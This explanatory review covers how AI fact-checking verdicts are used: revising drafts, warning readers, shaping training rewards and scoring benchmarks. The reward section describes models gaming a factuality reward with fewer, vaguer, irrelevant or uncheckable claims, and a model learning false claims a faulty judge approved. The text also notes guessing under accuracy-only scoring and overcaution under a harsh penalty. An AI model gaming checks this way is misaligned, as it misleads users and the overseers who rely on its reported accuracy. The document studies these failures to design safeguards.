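RARR, a system from 2023, set the pattern for revision. A language model writes questions about a draft, searches for evidence on each one, and checks whether the evidence conflicts with the draft. If it does, the model edits the draft and tries to change as little else as possible. The RARR paper measures how much of the original survives as well as how well the evidence supports the new text. The first measure is necessary because a model could score perfectly on the second by replacing the draft with a copy of the evidence.

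Revision works best for contradicted claims, because the conflicting evidence usually contains the correction. When the verdict is "not enough evidence", the model has nothing to put in the claim's place. If a search finds no record of the engineering society's vote of thanks to Joseph Strauss, a model told to make the sentence fit the evidence may substitute another fact about him. It would be safer to revise only the contradicted claims and to delete the others or mark them as unverified.

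A wrong flag can lead a model to replace a true sentence with a false one. Suppose a model correctly writes that the Golden Gate Bridge had the world's longest main span until 1964. The verifier finds a page from 1960 that describes the span as the longest, and flags the sentence. The model then changes it to "Its main span is the longest in the world". This does more harm than deleting the sentence, because the new claim is false but has a source, and it would pass a second check against the same page.

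Whether revision helps overall depends on how often this happens. As before, *p* is the share of claims that are false, *r* the verifier's recall and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly flags. If the model corrects a share *c* of the false claims it receives and spoils a share *d* of the true ones, revision reduces the number of false claims only if

*prc* > *f*(1 − *p*)*d*

In the earlier example, a verifier checks 1,000 claims and catches 36 of the 40 false ones, but also flags 48 true ones. If the model corrects 80% of the false claims it receives, it removes about 29 errors. If it also makes a quarter of the wrongly flagged claims false, it adds 12 errors, and the total falls from 40 to 23. If it makes three quarters of them false, it adds 36, and the total rises to 47. A developer can reduce this share by letting the model leave a sentence alone when the evidence doesn't clearly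 conflict with it. Keeping the original wording next to each change would let an editor reverse the bad ones.

Models seem to gain little from reconsidering their answers without new evidence. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and then choose the better answer. Accuracy rose from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 50% to 51% for GPT-5, from 49% to 51% for Grok 4 and from 46% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models chose between answers rather than rewriting them, but the result fits Bronder's finding that a model withdrew its unsupported claims only when a tool supplied the missing value.

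### Warnings and checking tools for readers

A product can leave the text unchanged and show the flag, letting readers decide whether to trust the claim. This helps only if readers notice the flag, understand it and give it the right weight.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a reply that contained false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was. They also gave each participant a small warning icon, a button that they had to click to check the reply, an optional button to check it, or no way to check it.

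Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The warning icon alone did not reduce their trust. Only people who clicked a button became more sceptical, and nearly half clicked it when doing so was optional.

People who choose to click may already be more sceptical, so the check may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't give separate results for the two buttons or the size of any effect. Every participant also received false information, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true from false.

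An earlier experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2024, tested true statements as well as false ones. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed people political headlines with or without fact checks by ChatGPT. The model recognized 90% of the false headlines, but on average its checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them.

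The second effect is a particular problem for "not enough evidence" labels. A reader may take "unsure" to mean that a verifier looked for problems and found none. A label such as "We found no source for this" is harder to mistake for approval, though this experiment did not test that wording.

### Whether explanations help readers spot errors

A product can also show the reasoning behind an answer so that readers can look for mistakes themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether this works. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether answers to competition-level mathematics problems, 40 in all, were correct. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight others with the model's explanation.

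The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% of the time with it. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that explanations do harm, but the results suggest that they gave these students little help. The students had all passed a test of mathematical and English reading skills, and they could often work out the answer on their own.

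Three small language models did the same task. They were right 55% of the time when they had to judge an answer immediately, and 85% of the time when they also saw the explanation. They did equally well without the explanation if they could reason first. Explanations therefore seem most useful to readers who could not otherwise check the answer, but these readers are also less able to notice when a convincing explanation is wrong.

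To compare explanations from different models, Zhu and colleagues sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then measured how often raters in each group judged correctly with the explanation, and averaged the four results. A rater who accepted every answer would score 50%, however accurate the model was.

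By this measure, training made models more accurate without making their errors easier to spot. Developers train a model on examples of good answers, and later train it to produce the answers that people or other models prefer. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that Tulu 3.1, a small open model, gave to school arithmetic problems. Raters had accepted all of these answers when shown no explanation. They rejected 72% of them when shown an explanation from the earlier stage of training, but only 60% when shown one from the later stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the later training makes all of a model's explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

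Across seven models too, the most accurate tended to give the explanations that helped raters least. This may be partly because a strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and errors on those are more difficult to spot however the model explains them. The four groups correct for this only roughly. Apart from the small study with students, the evidence comes from model raters.

Changing the style of the explanation or adding words to express confidence did not help, but two other methods did. For mathematics, a model compared the explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out inconsistencies. For factual questions, the model added the results of an outside fact check. This is a good reason for a product to show readers the evidence a verifier found instead of asking the model to explain its answer.

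### Verdicts as training rewards

A developer can also use verdicts to change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a verifier checks the claims in each, and a formula turns each answer's verdicts into a number, the reward. Training then makes answers with a higher reward more likely.

The model learns whatever raises the reward, and that may not be accuracy. If the reward is simply the share of claims that the verifier supports, there are several easy ways to increase it:

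| What the model learns to do | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Make fewer claims | It says only that Marie Curie was a physicist | Reward the number of supported claims |
| Make vaguer claims | It writes "early in the century" instead of "1911" | Reward detail |
| Add true but pointless claims | It mentions that Paris is in France | Check relevance |
| Make claims the verifier can't check | It writes that her colleagues secretly envied her | Count such claims as unsupported, or reject the answer |

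The last evasion works if the verifier doesn't count uncheckable claims. But counting every uncheckable statement as an error would also discourage advice, comparisons and opinions that the user asked for.

Liu and Wang, who trained a model to state its confidence in each claim, use a reward that blocks some of these evasions. If *z* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, the reward for an answer is

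the sum of (*z* − *ε*) over all its claims, with *ε* = 0.6

Each supported claim adds 0.4 to the reward, and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6. Ten claims of which eight are supported earn 8 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 2.0, while a single supported claim earns 0.4, so making fewer claims no longer raises the reward by itself. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being supported. If *ε* were 0, adding claims would never lower the reward. At a value of 1, no claim could raise it and the model would do best to make none. In Liu and Wang's tests, that value did make the model overcautious and reduce its coverage.

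Other models check that the claims are relevant, verifiable and consistent with the model's reasoning. If an answer fails any of these checks, its reward is −1, whatever its claims would otherwise earn. The checks may stop the vaguest claims, but they don't measure detail, so a vague claim still earns the same 0.4 as a precise one and is more likely to be supported.

L2RF, a method that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues published in 2025, rewards detail directly, along with accuracy and relevance. They had found that a model trained on a factuality score alone learned to write less detailed or less relevant answers. They reported that with the combined reward, the rate of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23 percentage points across six benchmarks, while detail rose by 23% and overall helpfulness did not decline.

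Liu and Wang report that 90% of their model's claims were supported on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, compared with 79% for L2RF. On biographies, the figures were 66% and 47%. To measure coverage, they compared answers with reference lists of facts. The trained model included about as many of these facts as the original model, which is some evidence that the gains didn't come from saying less.

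The comparison favours Liu and Wang's model in two ways. VeriScore supplied the model's training labels and also graded the final test. The model also wrote its own list of claims for grading, whereas VeriScore extracted the other models' claims. A fairer test would use a different verifier and extract every model's claims in the same way. The main results also don't include a helpfulness score.

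A model can learn to exploit a verifier's mistakes as well as its formula during training. In Metales and Grabenheinrich's simulation, the model learned nearly every false claim that the judge approved, so people should keep checking a sample of verdicts throughout training.

### Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer

Verdicts also affect models through benchmarks, because developers use the scores to decide which methods to keep. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test, where a wild guess may earn a point but a blank never does.

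Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, give an example from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions in their test above. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy alone.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models will always need to decline some questions. A model can't infer a person's birthday from a pattern, so it must have learned the date in training. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that the error rate after the first stage of training is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead,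 but a benchmark that scores only accuracy gives developers no reason to do this.

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*. Subtracting points for errors has the same effect. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and an error costs *L*, answering pays when

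*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Liu and Wang's reward applies the same rule to single claims, with a threshold of 60%.

School exams have used similar penalties. The proposal adds an "open rubric", which states the scoring in the question so that the model can adjust. A medical question could require 90% confidence, while a request for ideas could allow guessing.

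To show how the usual scoring discourages caution, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on four models. Each model answered a question twice, then gave the first answer if it judged the two consistent and declined otherwise. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Correct, no check | Wrong, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
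|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and seven correct ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score, whether or not the question stated the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reward the check. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18, presumably because the model guessed less. Kalai and colleagues report that a check also helped under an open rubric with no penalty, but that was a different check, in which the model chose the better answer and never declined.

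Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some objections. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be, so a model that follows a stated threshold may still misjudge an ordinary question. The penalty is hard to choose because the harm from an error depends on the situation. The scheme also doesn't allow for an answer such as "I would guess 1964, but I'm not certain", which may be more useful than either a confident answer or a refusal.

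Long answers are harder to score. A benchmark can give credit for declining a fixed question, but nobody knows how many doubtful claims a model left out of a biography. If each omission earned points, a model could get credit for any number of them. A benchmark avoids this if it penalizes unsupported claims and gives nothing for omissions, but it then has to reward the model for including the facts that the reader wanted. It can do so by checking the answer against a list of expected facts, as in Liu and Wang's test of coverage, but somebody has to write that list for every question.
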